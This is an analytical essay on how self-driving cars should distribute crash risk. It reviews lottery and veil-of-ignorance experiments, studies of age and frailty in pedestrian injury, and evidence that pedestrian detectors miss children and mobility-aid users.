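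The third experiment asked 389 participants in the United States about an empty self-driving car that had to kill one pedestrian or two, or choose at random. 68% wanted it to kill the one and 31% wanted it to randomise. Randomising raises the expected number of deaths from 1 to 1.5, so nearly a third of the sample accepted an average of half an extra death per crash to give the lone pedestrian an even chance. Support for randomising was higher in a separate hospital scenario, where it would not obviously lead to more deaths. An algorithm could save only one of two patients, a 50-year-old with a 75% chance of survival or a 59-year-old with an 85% chance, and 51% of 372 participants chose the lottery.

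All of these choosers were deciding what should happen to other people, not choosing from behind a veil, and Bodenschatz and colleagues leave open whether people would accept a lottery that might kill them. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the three pedestrians would have a two-in-three chance of survival if the car killed the one, and a one-in-two chance if it randomised. A self-interested person behind a veil with per-person odds therefore has a reason to reject the lottery, and the 31% might shrink.

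Wanting a lottery is also different from having no opinion. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, a November 2021 survey of 406 people, let participants decline to express a preference between swerving and staying on course. They did so in 18.9% of 3,158 answers. An experiment that offers a lottery but no way to abstain may count some people who would have abstained as supporters of equal chances.

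### What "treating people equally" can mean

In *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) criticised the Moral Machine for forcing people to choose between victims. When participants could say that the car should treat people equally, most preferred that to having it consider features such as age or gender. But engineers can't program a car to treat people equally without a definition of equal treatment.

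Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* that most people who ask for equal treatment really want impartiality, meaning that the victims' personal characteristics play no part in the decision. Impartiality only excludes certain reasons for choosing, so the car also needs a rule that determines what it does, and several very different rules are impartial.

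Suppose a car with one passenger is heading for three pedestrians, and either the passenger or all three pedestrians must die. The table shows the results of five impartial rules in this case. The weighted lottery picks one of the four people at random and saves everyone on that person's side.

| Rule | Passenger's chance | Each pedestrian's chance | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on course | 100% | 0% | 3 |
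| Fair coin toss | 50% | 50% | 2 |
| Alternate from one crash to the next | 50% in the long run | 50% in the long run | 2 |
| Weighted lottery | 25% | 75% | 1.5 |
| Least total | 0% | 100% | 1 |

Only the coin toss gives both sides an equal chance in each crash. Alternating between the two sides gives the same split over many crashes, but anyone who knew what the last car had done would know which side would die next. Staying on course doesn't depend on who the people are, but the pedestrians can reasonably object that they have no chance merely because they were standing in the way.

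Supporters of the coin toss can make a similar complaint about the least-total rule, which gives the passenger no chance of being saved because three people happen to be on the other side. But the toss is flawed because extra people don't change its odds. If there were thirty pedestrians instead of three, the car would still toss a fair coin, with 15.5 expected deaths. The weighted lottery gives every individual the same influence on the outcome, so with thirty pedestrians the passenger's chance of being saved falls to about 3%. The lottery is an attractive middle position, but it still leads to more expected deaths than the least-total rule.

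Paulo and colleagues tested three of these rules with 102 people recruited online. The dilemmas were between a man and a woman, a doctor and a homeless person, and a child and an elderly person. In each one, participants could have the car kill either person or follow one impartial rule. They chose the impartial rule 76% of the time when it was inaction, 67% when it was random choice and 61% when it was alternation. Many people who want a car to ignore personal characteristics therefore don't specifically want a lottery. They may prefer inaction because the car then doesn't deliberately redirect the danger at anyone.

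The kind of dilemma made more difference than the rule. Participants chose the impartial option 90% of the time for gender and 74% for social status, but only 41% for age. Every dilemma had one potential victim on each side, so being impartial never meant more deaths. The 67% for random choice therefore doesn't measure how many people would toss a coin between one person and three. Bodenschatz and colleagues' 31%, for one person against two, is a better guide.

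Rules can also be combined. Paulo and colleagues describe a car that will kill a mother and her child if it stays on course, only the child if it swerves left and only the mother if it swerves right. A random choice among all three actions has a one-in-three chance of killing both. It would be better to rule out staying on course and then choose at random between swerving left and swerving right. Someone who accepts this puts the number of lives first and uses a lottery only to break ties.

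### Does a lottery make sense on an ordinary road?

In ordinary driving, a car can share the danger between its neighbours by moving sideways, whereas in a crash dilemma the danger can't be shared and only a lottery can give the sides equal chances. In the earlier lane example with invented numbers, a car that drove much closer to one neighbour had 40 collisions per billion passes with that neighbour and 10 with the other. Choosing the side by coin toss would give 25 with each, while staying in the middle would give only 20 with each. The steady middle position is safer for everybody than switching at random because the danger rises more and more steeply as the gap shrinks.

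A lottery does better when only two settings are available. In the original overtaking example, a fair coin toss between the close and wide passes would leave the cyclist with 125 points of harm per million passes and each car occupant with 60. Choosing the wide pass at random about 78% of the time would equalise their risks, at about 83 points for each of the three people. This lottery is better than either pass alone by the maximin standard, and its total of 248 is slightly lower than the wide pass's 250. But a real car could also choose an intermediate gap, or wait.

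A lottery cannot remove every difference in risk. In the town with four policies, cyclists would face the highest risk whichever policy the lottery picked. The equal-chances rule would therefore require a new policy there, and like the equality rule, it could favour making everyone less safe.

A random choice would also make the car harder to predict. A cyclist who has seen several cars from the same fleet leave plenty of room may move out around a pothole, expecting the next car to do the same. If the lottery has selected a close pass for that car, the randomness itself makes a collision more likely.

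She would gain little in return. In a crash dilemma, one toss decides whether a person lives, but a regular cyclist might experience thousands of passes a year. If each pass had a 78% chance of being wide, close to 78% of her passes would be wide, so her yearly risk would be almost the same as under a fixed policy with the same average. Chance also already determines which pass, if any, ends in a collision. Choosing a driving policy means deciding how large each person's risk should be, and tossing a coin doesn't answer that.

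The popularity of inaction in emergencies also doesn't transfer easily to deciding how much room to leave a cyclist. In an emergency, inaction means staying on course, but no particular amount of room counts as inaction.

Random choice is still useful for ties. If two routes are equally fast and carry the same total risk, a fleet that always takes the same one puts all of that risk on the people who live along it. Choosing at random for each trip, or alternating, would divide the risk between the two routes. Random choice is also useful when the estimated risks of two trajectories differ by less than the software can measure.

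## Testing what drives the choice and whether it lasts

People behind a veil may choose the policy that protects cyclists because they care about whoever faces the most danger, or because they fear turning out to be the cyclist. Someone who was only afraid has no reason to keep the policy once she learns she will be in a car. Researchers can investigate the motive by having people make the same choice when it affects only themselves. They can test whether the choice lasts by revealing people's positions and asking again. The main experiments of this kind are about money, not traffic.

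### Choosing a rule for an AI assistant

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies with 2,508 people in the United Kingdom, and analyses the answers of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant joined a group of four who harvested trees in separate fields, some dense and some sparse, and expected a bonus that grew with every tree. The participant chose one of two rules for an AI assistant that would help part of the group. The assistant worked in the sparse fields under the rule "Collect trees for the players who are most disadvantaged", and in the dense fields, where it could harvest more, under the rule "Collect as many trees as possible".

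The first rule is close to maximin, and the second is the counterpart for gains of the least-total rule for risks. Participants behind the veil chose before they learned which field was theirs, and the control group chose afterwards. The other three group members were bots, but the researchers presented them as people in every study except the fourth.

| Study | Recruits | What was different | Odds ratio for choosing the worst-off rule (95% confidence interval) |
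|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | Larger, preregistered repeat | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | Participants moved a figure around the fields in real time | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | Rules labelled only "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No significant effect (*p* = 0.21) |

The odds ratio compares the odds of choosing the worst-off rule behind the veil with the odds in the control group. If half the controls chose it, a ratio of 2.6 would mean that 72% of the veil group did. The first study's estimate of 9.3 is very imprecise. The two large studies are a better guide, and they suggest that the veil roughly doubles or triples the odds.

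Participants also chose the worst-off rule much more often here than in most experiments on income, perhaps because they had only two rules to choose from. Someone who wanted a guaranteed minimum and the highest total above it had to pick one of the extremes. Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing such mixed rules.

### Fairness or fear?

After the harvest, participants explained their choice in their own words. Raters, who didn't know which group each participant was in, marked whether the explanation mentioned fairness, equality or equity. In study 1, these mentions accounted for 51.2% of the variation in what people chose behind the veil, by a standard measure of statistical fit. Self-reported attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%, and political orientation for at most 2.5%. The veil also made people more likely to mention fairness in every study except the fourth, where the difference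 fell just short of statistical significance.

Weidinger and colleagues conclude that fairness drives the choice more than attitudes to risk do. They may be right, but their comparison is biased towards fairness. Participants explained their choice after making it, so anyone who had picked the rule for the "most disadvantaged" players would naturally mention fairness, whatever their motive. The questionnaire measured attitudes to risk separately from this choice, which makes a close match between the two less likely. One participant, who didn't know which field would be hers, wrote that "I figured I might as well make it more fair for everyone". She could have been thinking of the others or protecting herself against a bad field.

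Study 4 makes the explanations harder to interpret. A bot gains nothing from a bigger harvest, yet the veil still made people more likely to choose the worst-off rule, and mentions of fairness accounted for 29.8% of the variation, compared with 8.9% for attitudes to risk. Concern for other people can't explain that, so some participants may have chosen fairness out of habit, without asking whether anyone would benefit, and others may have been protecting their own bonus and calling it fairness. The result is only just significant (*p* = 0.049), so it would be unwise to rely on it heavily. Participants behind the veil mentioned fairness more often when they thought the others were human, which suggests that at least some of the concern for others was real.

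In study 5, participants saw bar charts of what each rule would do but no description of it, and the veil no longer had a significant effect. A smaller effect could have been missed, because with 196 people left to analyse, about 98 in each group, the study could reliably detect only a difference of roughly 20 percentage points or more. But the word "disadvantaged" may have contributed to the veil's effect in the other studies. Bruno and colleagues also used neutral labels, and many of their participants chose maximin anyway, so people can recognise such a rule from the numbers. It is still uncertain whether the veil makes them choose it more often when the wording gives no hint.

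### The same gamble with nobody else in it

A more direct way to separate the motives is to keep the risk and remove the other people. Schildberg-Hörisch did this with a game about money in *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?* (2010). Her working paper of the same title (Hörisch, 2008) gives the full design and results for 167 students at the University of Mannheim.

The game has two roles. One person, the dictator, starts with €12 and the other, the receiver, with nothing. Half of any money the dictator transfers is lost on the way, so if she transfers *x* euros, she keeps 12 − *x* and the receiver gets *x*/2. Transferring €8 leaves each of them with €4. There were three versions:

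- In the ordinary version, the participant knew she was the dictator.
- In the veil version, she decided how much the dictator would transfer, and then had an even chance of being paid as the dictator or as the receiver. Another participant got the other amount.
- In the solo version, she faced the same amounts and the same even chance, but nobody got the other amount.

Her expected payment in the last two versions is 6 − *x*/4 euros. Transferring nothing gives the highest expected payment, €6, while an equal split guarantees €4. A self-interested person might still transfer something as insurance against getting nothing, and the solo version measures how much. Anything she transfers behind the veil beyond that amount must be for the other person's sake.

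| | Average transfer | Chose the equal split |
|---|---|---|
| Knew she was the dictator | €1.61 | not reported |
| Veil | €3.48 | 13.7% |
| Solo | €3.07 | 4.2% |

Participants transferred more than twice as much behind the veil as when they knew they were the dictator, but they transferred almost as much as behind the veil when nobody else was involved. On average, most of the increase behind the veil therefore looks like insurance. The difference between the veil and solo averages is not statistically significant when the two sets of choices are compared as groups, but it is significant among the 131 people who made both choices (*p* = 0.037). Of these, 35% transferred more behind the veil than alone, 44% the same amount and 21% less.

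The last 21% bought less insurance when somebody else was involved, even though insurance would have made the outcome more equal. They seem to have wanted to avoid wasting money that the other person could have had. Concern for others can therefore lead people to favour either the least-total rule or maximin, and the two effects partly cancel out in the average.

Fourteen people chose the equal split behind the veil but not alone, while three chose it both times. Extreme caution is a poor explanation for the fourteen's choices, which counters the old objection that only someone with unlimited fear of risk could favour maximin. However, they were only about a tenth of the sample. The average effect came almost entirely from women, whose transfers rose from €3.69 alone to €5.00 behind the veil, while men's rose only from €2.72 to €2.81. Only 40 women took part in the veil version, so the size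 of this difference is uncertain, but a traffic study that recruited mostly men could easily miss a concern for others that is common among women.

More recent work supports treating the two motives as separate. *Measuring tastes for equity and aggregate wealth behind the veil of ignorance* (Heufer, Shachat and Xu, 2025) paired a series of choices about how to distribute wealth with solo investment choices that carried exactly the same risks. Participants fell into distinct types, some leaning towards equality and others towards the largest total. Their types were unrelated to their attitudes to risk, which surprised the researchers. A general risk questionnaire is therefore a poor substitute for a solo choice if the aim is to learn what someone wants for other people.

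*Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) compares the gambles people would accept for their own life satisfaction with the inequality they would accept in society. Most people (73%) were more averse to inequality in society than to risk in their own lives. The two would be equal if people judged a society only by imagining that they could be anyone in it. Some refused any gamble for society that involved death, however good the odds. Such gambles resemble traffic risk more than a game for a few euros does, and the refusals suggest that choices about money may understate how much people care about the distribution of physical harm.

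The insurance motive should also matter less in traffic. A cautious person gives up some expected income because going without money hurts more than extra money helps. As the comparison of Harsanyi and Rawls showed, this reasoning doesn't apply if death is the only harm. It does apply when injuries differ in severity, since someone might accept several more broken wrists to avoid one case of paralysis.

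### Groups that wanted a floor

When people could choose a compromise, few chose maximin. In *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) report 98 experiments with groups of five students in Canada, the United States and Poland. The students first studied four rules for distributing income and took a test on them. In the basic version, they also practised with small payments. The table shows one example from the experiments. Its averages are calculated using the share of people in each income class from *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026), a project that repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students.

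| Distribution | Lowest income | Highest income | Average | Rule that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12,000 | $32,000 | $20,750 | Highest average |
| 2 | $13,000 | $28,000 | $19,150 | Highest average with a gap of at most $15,000 between richest and poorest |
| 3 | $14,000 | $31,000 | $19,850 | Highest average with a floor of $14,000 |
| 4 | $15,000 | $21,000 | $18,050 | Highest floor (maximin) |

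Most groups then had to agree unanimously on a rule, without knowing which distributions it would apply to or which income class each member would land in. If they failed, the experimenters picked a distribution at random. Of the 81 groups that made a choice, 78% chose the highest average with a floor, ten chose the highest average alone, and only one chose maximin. The example helps explain these choices, since going from distribution 3 to distribution 4 raises the lowest income by $1,000 but lowers the average by $1,800.

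A floor under incomes corresponds to a risk cap in traffic, so these results are a good reason to include a cap among the options. But the students agreed much less about the level of the floor, which ranged from $2,000 to $24,000. Groups whose members favoured redistribution more chose higher floors, and this attitude accounted for 44% of the variation. A veil may therefore help people agree to cap every road user's risk, while the level of the cap still depends on opinions they held beforehand.

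Students gave different reasons for wanting a floor. One seemed concerned for others, worrying that without a decent floor "a lot of people are going to be starving", while another liked knowing that "you're not going to walk away empty". Frohlich and Oppenheimer had no solo version to separate concern for others from concern for oneself. They also had no control group whose members knew their positions, so the veil may not have produced the preference for a floor. After reading only a short description of the rules, 57% of participants already ranked the floor first, and this rose to 70% after the group discussion and vote.

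The researchers tested whether talk of justice influenced the answers. In one version, they removed the word from the instructions and described the task as a committee's decision about money. Groups that chose a floor set it at about the same level as before, averaging $12,413 compared with $12,125. Each average comes from only four groups. Both versions also still described in words what each rule would do, so the change was milder than using bare letters, as in Weidinger and colleagues' fifth study.

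### Keeping the rule after the veil is lifted

Weidinger and colleagues also checked whether people would stand by their choice. After the harvest, they randomly assigned each participant a new field and asked which rule they would choose for another round. The answers are most informative for people whose original rule had helped them in the first field but would not help them in the second. In the first three studies, those who had chosen behind the veil were more likely to keep their rule, with odds ratios of 8.6, 3.8 and 3.3.

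In study 2, 66% of the veil group and 30% of the control group kept the worst-off rule though it now went against their interest. There was no similar gap for the largest-harvest rule. Of those who had chosen it and then moved to a sparse field, 29% of the veil group and 33% of the control group kept it.

The comparison between 66% and 30% has a problem, because the two groups chose the worst-off rule under different conditions. Control participants in a sparse field knew that the rule would help them, so selfish people had good reason to choose it and then to drop it when they moved to a dense field. Selfish people behind the veil had less reason to choose it. The veil group could therefore keep the rule more often even if the veil had changed nobody's mind.

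A rough calculation can test whether this is the whole explanation. Suppose both groups contain the same mix of people who always choose the worst-off rule, people who always choose the largest harvest, and people who choose whatever helps them once they know their field. The controls' figures of 30% and 33% then imply that these types make up about 22%, 26% and 52% of participants. In the veil group, 66% of those who chose the worst-off rule kept it. If they were all people who always choose that rule, only about a third of the group can have chosen it at first. But Weidinger and colleagues report that most did. The veil therefore seems to have made some people more committed to the rule, although part of the gap probably comes from who chose it in each group.

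The strength of the commitment is less clear. The second round was hypothetical, so keeping the same rule had no real consequences, and some people may have kept it only to appear consistent. Study 2 took participants about 11 minutes on average, so it provides little evidence of whether they would feel the same a month later. When participants knew the others were bots or saw only neutral labels, the veil did not significantly affect whether they kept their rule.

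Frohlich and Oppenheimer made the consequences more real. They had students correct spelling mistakes in passages by the sociologist Talcott Parsons, paid them for each correction, and taxed the higher earners to bring everyone up to the floor. Eleven of the groups they compared had chosen the floor, and ten had it imposed on them. After three rounds of work and taxes, 66 of 105 people ranked the floor first, compared with 68 before the work began. Those who paid the taxes were about as satisfied with the rule at the end as at the beginning.

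This is stronger evidence than a hypothetical second round, because the taxpayers knew by then how much the floor cost them. But they only ranked the rules again and couldn't vote to abolish the tax, and it is easier to keep approving of a rule when disapproving would change nothing. The work also took place in a single session among students with a small sum of money at stake, whereas a driver would live with a risk rule for years.

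### A test plan for traffic

A traffic study could combine the best parts of these designs. Suppose it uses three policies from the example town: A has the lowest total risk, B protects cyclists best, and C is the choice under a cap of 15. Participants form groups of ten with the same mix of road users as the town: one pedestrian, two cyclists and seven car occupants. Half learn their position at the start, and the other half choose from behind a veil with per-person odds.

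Imposing real injuries would be unethical, so each participant gets £10 and may lose it in a simulated crash. The researcher multiplies the town's injury rates by 1,000, which gives a cyclist a 20% chance of losing the money under A and a 10% chance under B. For someone behind the veil, the expected loss is 66p under A and 78p under B. Everyone who crashes loses the same amount, so caution is no reason to choose B. The same would be true if death were the only harm.

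Participants behind the veil choose twice, once for the whole group and once in a solo version with the same odds and amounts. The computer picks one of a participant's choices at random to count. Comparing the two helps to identify her motive:

| Solo choice | Choice for the group | Likely motive |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | Wants the lowest risk for herself, the lowest total, or both |
| A | B | Wants to protect the people at greatest risk |
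| A | C | Wants to limit the highest risk, or to compromise |
| B | B | Fears the worst position, or has misread the odds |
| B | A | Accepts a worse position for some to reduce the total |

Repeating the task with per-role odds, which make B the safest choice for the participant, would separate the motives in the first row.

Half the participants see a table of risks for policies labelled with neutral letters. The others also read a plain description of each policy, such as "has the fewest crashes overall" or "keeps the highest group's risk as low as possible", with no mention of fairness or disadvantage. If the veil has an effect only among participants who read the descriptions, the researcher should report that the result depends on the wording. The researcher should randomize the order of the solo and group choices and the order of the policies on the screen, because the fixed order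 in the first study by Bruno and colleagues made its results harder to interpret. Participants should explain their choices only after making all of them, so that writing about fairness in one task doesn't influence the next.

The researcher then reveals the positions and holds a second vote, which must also have a chance of counting. The researcher should compare *all* the car occupants who started behind the veil with *all* those who knew from the start that they would be in a car. Chance assigned the positions in both groups, so this avoids the selection problem in the tree-harvesting studies. If 50% of the first group and 30% of the second voted for B, the veil would have had an effect that lasted after people learned their positions. If the shares were equal, any effect it had on the first vote would have disappeared. The researcher should make the same comparison for cyclists, who could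 abandon A once they learn how it disadvantages them.

The study would need about 390 car occupants in each of the two groups, and so about 1,120 participants altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between those groups. The researchers should invite all participants back after a few weeks, assign them new positions and hold the vote again. They should also ask separate questions that describe the same policies in terms of serious injuries instead of lost money. The answers would be hypothetical, but they could show whether people who accept policy A when £10 is at stake still accept it when a cyclist could lose the use of her legs.

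## Including road users who are known to be more easily hurt

So far, every pedestrian in the example town has been equally easy to hurt. Real pedestrians include six-year-olds, wheelchair users and eighty-year-olds with brittle bones. A *known vulnerability* is a lasting feature, such as age, frailty or disability, that raises a person's risk and that people know about before they choose the rule.

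Ordinary bad luck, such as meeting a distracted driver, varies from trip to trip, so over the years it falls fairly evenly on people who travel alike. But a frail pedestrian is more easily hurt on every trip. If the researcher lists only "pedestrian" as a position, people behind the veil can't see this lasting difference between pedestrians.

### What the word "pedestrian" hides

Suppose that 8 of the town's 10 pedestrians are ordinary and 2 are frail. The average for all pedestrians is the same as before under each of the four policies.

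| Serious injuries a year per 100,000 people | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pedestrians (8 in 100 road users) | 8 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Frail pedestrians (2 in 100) | 28 | 21 | 22 | 14 |
| All pedestrians (10 in 100) | 12 | 9 | 10 | 8.4 |
| Cyclists (20 in 100) | 20 | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Car occupants (70 in 100) | 2 | 7 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

Listing frail pedestrians as a separate position changes what several of the rules select, although nothing about the roads or the cars has changed.

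| Rule | All pedestrians as one position | Frail pedestrians listed separately |
|---|---|---|
| Least total | A | A |
| Equality | B | B |
| Maximin | B | D |
| Cap of 15 | C | D |
| Per-role odds, selfish chooser | B | D |

Someone who chose B to protect whoever was in most danger would have made a mistake without being able to notice it, because she saw a rate of 9 for pedestrians while frail pedestrians faced 21, which is 50% higher than under D. The cap of 15 selected C when pedestrians were treated as one group, but frail pedestrians face a rate of 22 under C, so only D meets the cap.

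The least-total rule still selects A because regrouping people doesn't change the sum. The equality rule still selects B, but for a reason that is harder to defend. Only 4% of the pairs of people it compares include a frail pedestrian, so her large disadvantage barely affects the score.

With per-role odds, D now has the lowest expected risk at 9.9, compared with 11 under B, 11.9 under C and 14.5 under A. This is weak support for D, because these odds give a selfish chooser a one-in-four chance of being in a role held by only two people in a hundred. Splitting car occupants into several roles changed the result just as easily in the other direction.

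Over fifty years of travel under A, a frail pedestrian has about a 1.4% chance of a serious injury, compared with 0.4% for an ordinary pedestrian and 0.1% for a car occupant.

Age is a special case because most people eventually grow old. If every pedestrian were ordinary for 80% of her walking life and frail for the other 20%, her average yearly risk would be 12 under A and 8.4 under D. Even a selfish young pedestrian would then have a reason to care about the old. Someone born with a bone disease, however, has the higher risk all her life. Other people may become disabled through accident or illness, but many never will, so self-interest gives them a much weaker reason to protect her.

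### How much age adds to the harm

Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, analysed 202 crashes in which the front of a vehicle struck a pedestrian aged 16 or over. They fitted formulas for the chance of injury at each impact speed. For a vehicle with a bonnet of average height, and averaging over men and women, the formula for a serious or fatal injury reduces to

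*L* = −0.460 + 0.091 × (speed in km/h − 42.79) + 0.029 × (age − 42.42)

where the probability is 1 / (1 + e^−*L*). It gives these chances:

| Impact speed | Aged 30 | Aged 55 | Aged 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 5% | 10% | 19% |
| 30 km/h | 12% | 22% | 37% |
| 40 km/h | 25% | 41% | 59% |
| 50 km/h | 46% | 64% | 78% |

Fifty extra years of age raise a pedestrian's odds of serious injury as much as 16 km/h (10 mph) of extra speed. According to the formula, fifty years multiply the odds by about four, but the margin of error runs from less than two to about eighteen, since three quarters of the pedestrians were 57 or younger.

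Larger sets of crash records support the general pattern. *Comparing pedestrian safety between electric and internal combustion engine vehicles* uses casualty records from 2019 to 2022, in which the odds that a pedestrian's injury was serious or fatal were about 3.3 times as high for people over 75 as for children of five and under. *Injury severity and injury patterns in older road users in road traffic*, based on German crash investigations, finds that older car occupants and cyclists, as well as older pedestrians, are more likely to suffer serious injuries, especially after 75. *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025), a review from the Road Safety Foundation, a British charity, cites a German estimate that a 37-year-old motorcyclist has a 10% risk of serious injury in a collision with a car at a closing speed of 48 km/h, while a 65-year-old has the same risk at about 30 km/h.

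Frailty mostly raises the harm from a collision rather than the chance of one. According to the 2023 federal data in Piedmont Exedra's *Why car crashes are more dangerous*, older American pedestrians are not injured more often than younger ones, but they are more likely to die. The epidemiologist Andrew Rundle notes in the article that they also cross more slowly and may not notice a car or get out of its way in time. Perhaps they compensate by taking more care or going out less, which would keep injuries down but place a burden on them that crash records don't include.

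The evidence on children is mixed. *Passenger and heavy vehicle collisions with pedestrians*, a study by Schubert, Babisch and colleagues that the robotaxi company Waymo has put on its website, used 3,112 German collisions between pedestrians and passenger vehicles. After taking collision speed into account, it found a higher risk of injury for children than for young adults. In *Injury and fatality risks for child pedestrians and cyclists on public roads*, however, pedestrians under ten in collisions with cars had about a third of the fatality risk of those in their twenties. Cyclists under ten in collisions with trucks or buses had about twice the fatality risk of cyclists in their twenties. Children may be injured more easily and still die less often if most of their collisions happen on slow streets. Researchers shouldn't give children and frail adults the same risk figures just because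 both count as vulnerable.

A policy that works well on average can do little for the frail. *Impact of lowering the maximum speed limit of city roads* compares emergency patients in South Korea before and after a nationwide reduction in the limit. The number of pedestrians with mild or moderate injuries fell by 44%, and the number with severe injuries fell by 33%. But bad outcomes fell by only 13% among people aged 80 and over, and rose by about 10% among people in their seventies. Growth in the older population may explain some of this, since these figures are counts of patients, not rates.

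### Whether the car notices who is there

A self-driving car can protect a child only if it detects her, and it can give a frail adult extra room only if it can tell that she is frail.

In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors, programs that find people in camera images. Human annotators had labelled 20,115 of the people in the street scenes as children or adults. On average, the share of children that the detectors missed was 20.14% higher than the share of adults, apparently in percentage points. The overall gaps for gender and skin tone were only 1.19% and 0.44%. An earlier audit, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), also found that detectors performed worse on children.

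These detectors are several years old, and each worked from single camera images. A real car has several frames to work with, and often radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The results are good evidence that camera software tends to miss children more often, but they don't show how often a current self-driving car misses them.

There is less evidence about wheelchair users. The US disability rights organisation DREDF (2025) warns that the data used to train self-driving software often leave out wheelchair users. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) note in *PMMA* that well-known public driving datasets label people as pedestrians without recording whether they use a mobility aid. A detector trained on such data might still recognise a wheelchair user as a person, but nobody can use these datasets to measure how reliably it does so without adding the missing labels.

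Liu and her or his co-authors' own dataset helps to fill this gap.

Liu and colleagues filmed volunteers with wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a Montréal car park, labelled about 28,000 images and trained seven detectors on them. The table shows the best average precision for each group, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when a detector finds and correctly labels more people with fewer false alarms.

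| Group | Best average precision |
|---|---|
| People in self-propelled wheelchairs | 72.2 |
| Pedestrians without an aid | 44.1 |
| Cane users | 14.0 |

After training, the detectors recognised wheelchair users better than ordinary pedestrians, so missing data is a problem that developers can fix. They scored low on cane users largely because they confused them with pedestrians who have no aid. A car that makes this mistake still detects a person, but nothing that calls for leaving her more room. The volunteers were graduate students posing as people who use mobility aids, and the camera was on a four-metre pole, so results from a moving car among real users could be worse.

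Posture and obstructions also affect detection. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors, including versions of the recent YOLOv12, and found that hiding the lower-body joints reduced detection more than hiding the head or upper body. A parked car can hide a child's legs, and a wheelchair may partly hide its user's legs, though the study didn't test wheelchair users separately.

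Detection also involves a value judgement. *What Should AI See?* (Chan, Dardashti and colleagues, 2022) explains that image software estimates probabilities and then needs a rule for turning them into a decision. The usual rule is to choose the most likely label, which treats every mistake as equally bad. If the software gives a 5% probability that a shape is a child and 95% that it is empty road, the result is "road". But if overlooking a child counts as more than 19 times as bad as braking for nothing, the rule that minimises expected harm gives "child". Chan and colleagues asked the public how bad such mistakes are relative to each other, and found highly significant differences between people who answered as passengers and those who answered as outside road users. The veil could therefore be useful in detection too, before the car chooses a speed.

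### Ventilators for the young

The best evidence on how a veil of ignorance affects judgements about age comes from medicine. In the 2021 study by Huang and colleagues, a hospital has one ventilator left. Staff are already preparing a 65-year-old for it when a 25-year-old arrives. Either patient will live to 80 with it. Participants judged whether it was acceptable for the doctor to give the ventilator to the younger patient.

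The veil group first imagined having a 50% chance of being each patient and said what they would want for themselves. Giving the ventilator to the older man offers a 50% chance of 15 more years, or 7.5 years on average. Giving it to the younger man offers a 50% chance of 55 more years, or 27.5 on average.

In the first study, with 414 people, 66% of the veil group and 53% of the control group accepted giving the ventilator to the younger patient. The second study aimed for 1,276 people and analysed 1,256. In that study, 61% of the veil group and 53% of the control group accepted it. There was also a large difference by age, which these averages don't show.

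| Accepted giving the ventilator to the younger patient (second study) | Control group | Veil group |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 30 | 66% | 62% |
| Aged 31 to 59 | 47% | 61% |
| Aged 60 and over | 33% | 62% |

Only 37 people in the veil group were 60 or over, so the true figure for this age group could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 76%. The researchers had excluded 45% of the veil group and 13% of the control group for failing comprehension questions. When they included everyone, the figure for older people in the veil group was 55%, still well above the 33% in the control group.

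Huang and colleagues conclude that the veil eliminated self-serving bias among older participants. That is reasonable, but these participants may also have sincerely believed that a hospital shouldn't rank patients by age. That belief had no role in the exercise, where participants had to compare years of life from a selfish point of view. The young hardly changed their minds, perhaps because the exercise led to the answer that already suited them. A veil can remove both a group's bias and its legitimate objection, and we can't tell from these percentages how much of each it removed.

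### When the veil helps the vulnerable

The same reasoning can favour older people on the road, because protection often benefits them more. Monfort and Mueller's formula for deaths illustrates this for a car that hits a pedestrian at 40 km/h instead of 50. The figures for remaining years of life are assumed round numbers.

| | Aged 30 | Aged 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of death at 50 km/h | 5.9% | 22.0% |
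| Chance of death at 40 km/h | 1.8% | 7.6% |
| Reduction, in percentage points | 4.1 | 14.4 |
| Remaining years if she survives | 50 | 9 |
| Expected years of life saved | 2.1 | 1.3 |

A chooser who counts deaths will see more benefit in slowing down for the 80-year-old, while one who counts years of life, as the ventilator exercise encouraged people to do, will see more in slowing down for the 30-year-old. The researcher's choice of unit can therefore decide whether the veil helps or disadvantages old people. The effect of age on deaths was not quite statistically significant in this sample, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

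Self-driving cars don't usually have to choose between protecting an old pedestrian and a young one. Slowing down protects both, whereas a ventilator can go to only one patient. The conflict is more often between pedestrians and people in cars, who would lose time or, as in the example town, take on some of the risk.

That conflict still leads a selfish chooser with per-person odds to reject D. Compared with A, D lowers each frail pedestrian's risk by 14, but the chooser has only a 2% chance of being one. D also raises each car occupant's risk by 3.5, and she has a 70% chance of being in a car. The gains for other pedestrians and cyclists don't make up the difference.

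Economists have found a more extreme version of the problem in the distribution of money. Roemer (2001), in *Egalitarianism against the Veil of Ignorance*, modelled a veil under which resources would go from disabled people to able-bodied ones. This could happen if a disability means that each pound does someone less good. A person who might turn out to be either disabled or able-bodied would then get the best expected result by giving more money to the able-bodied. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer (2008), in *The Veil of Ignorance Violates Priority*, show that Harsanyi's veil, once they specify how to compare different people's lives, conflicts with the view that the less able should come first.

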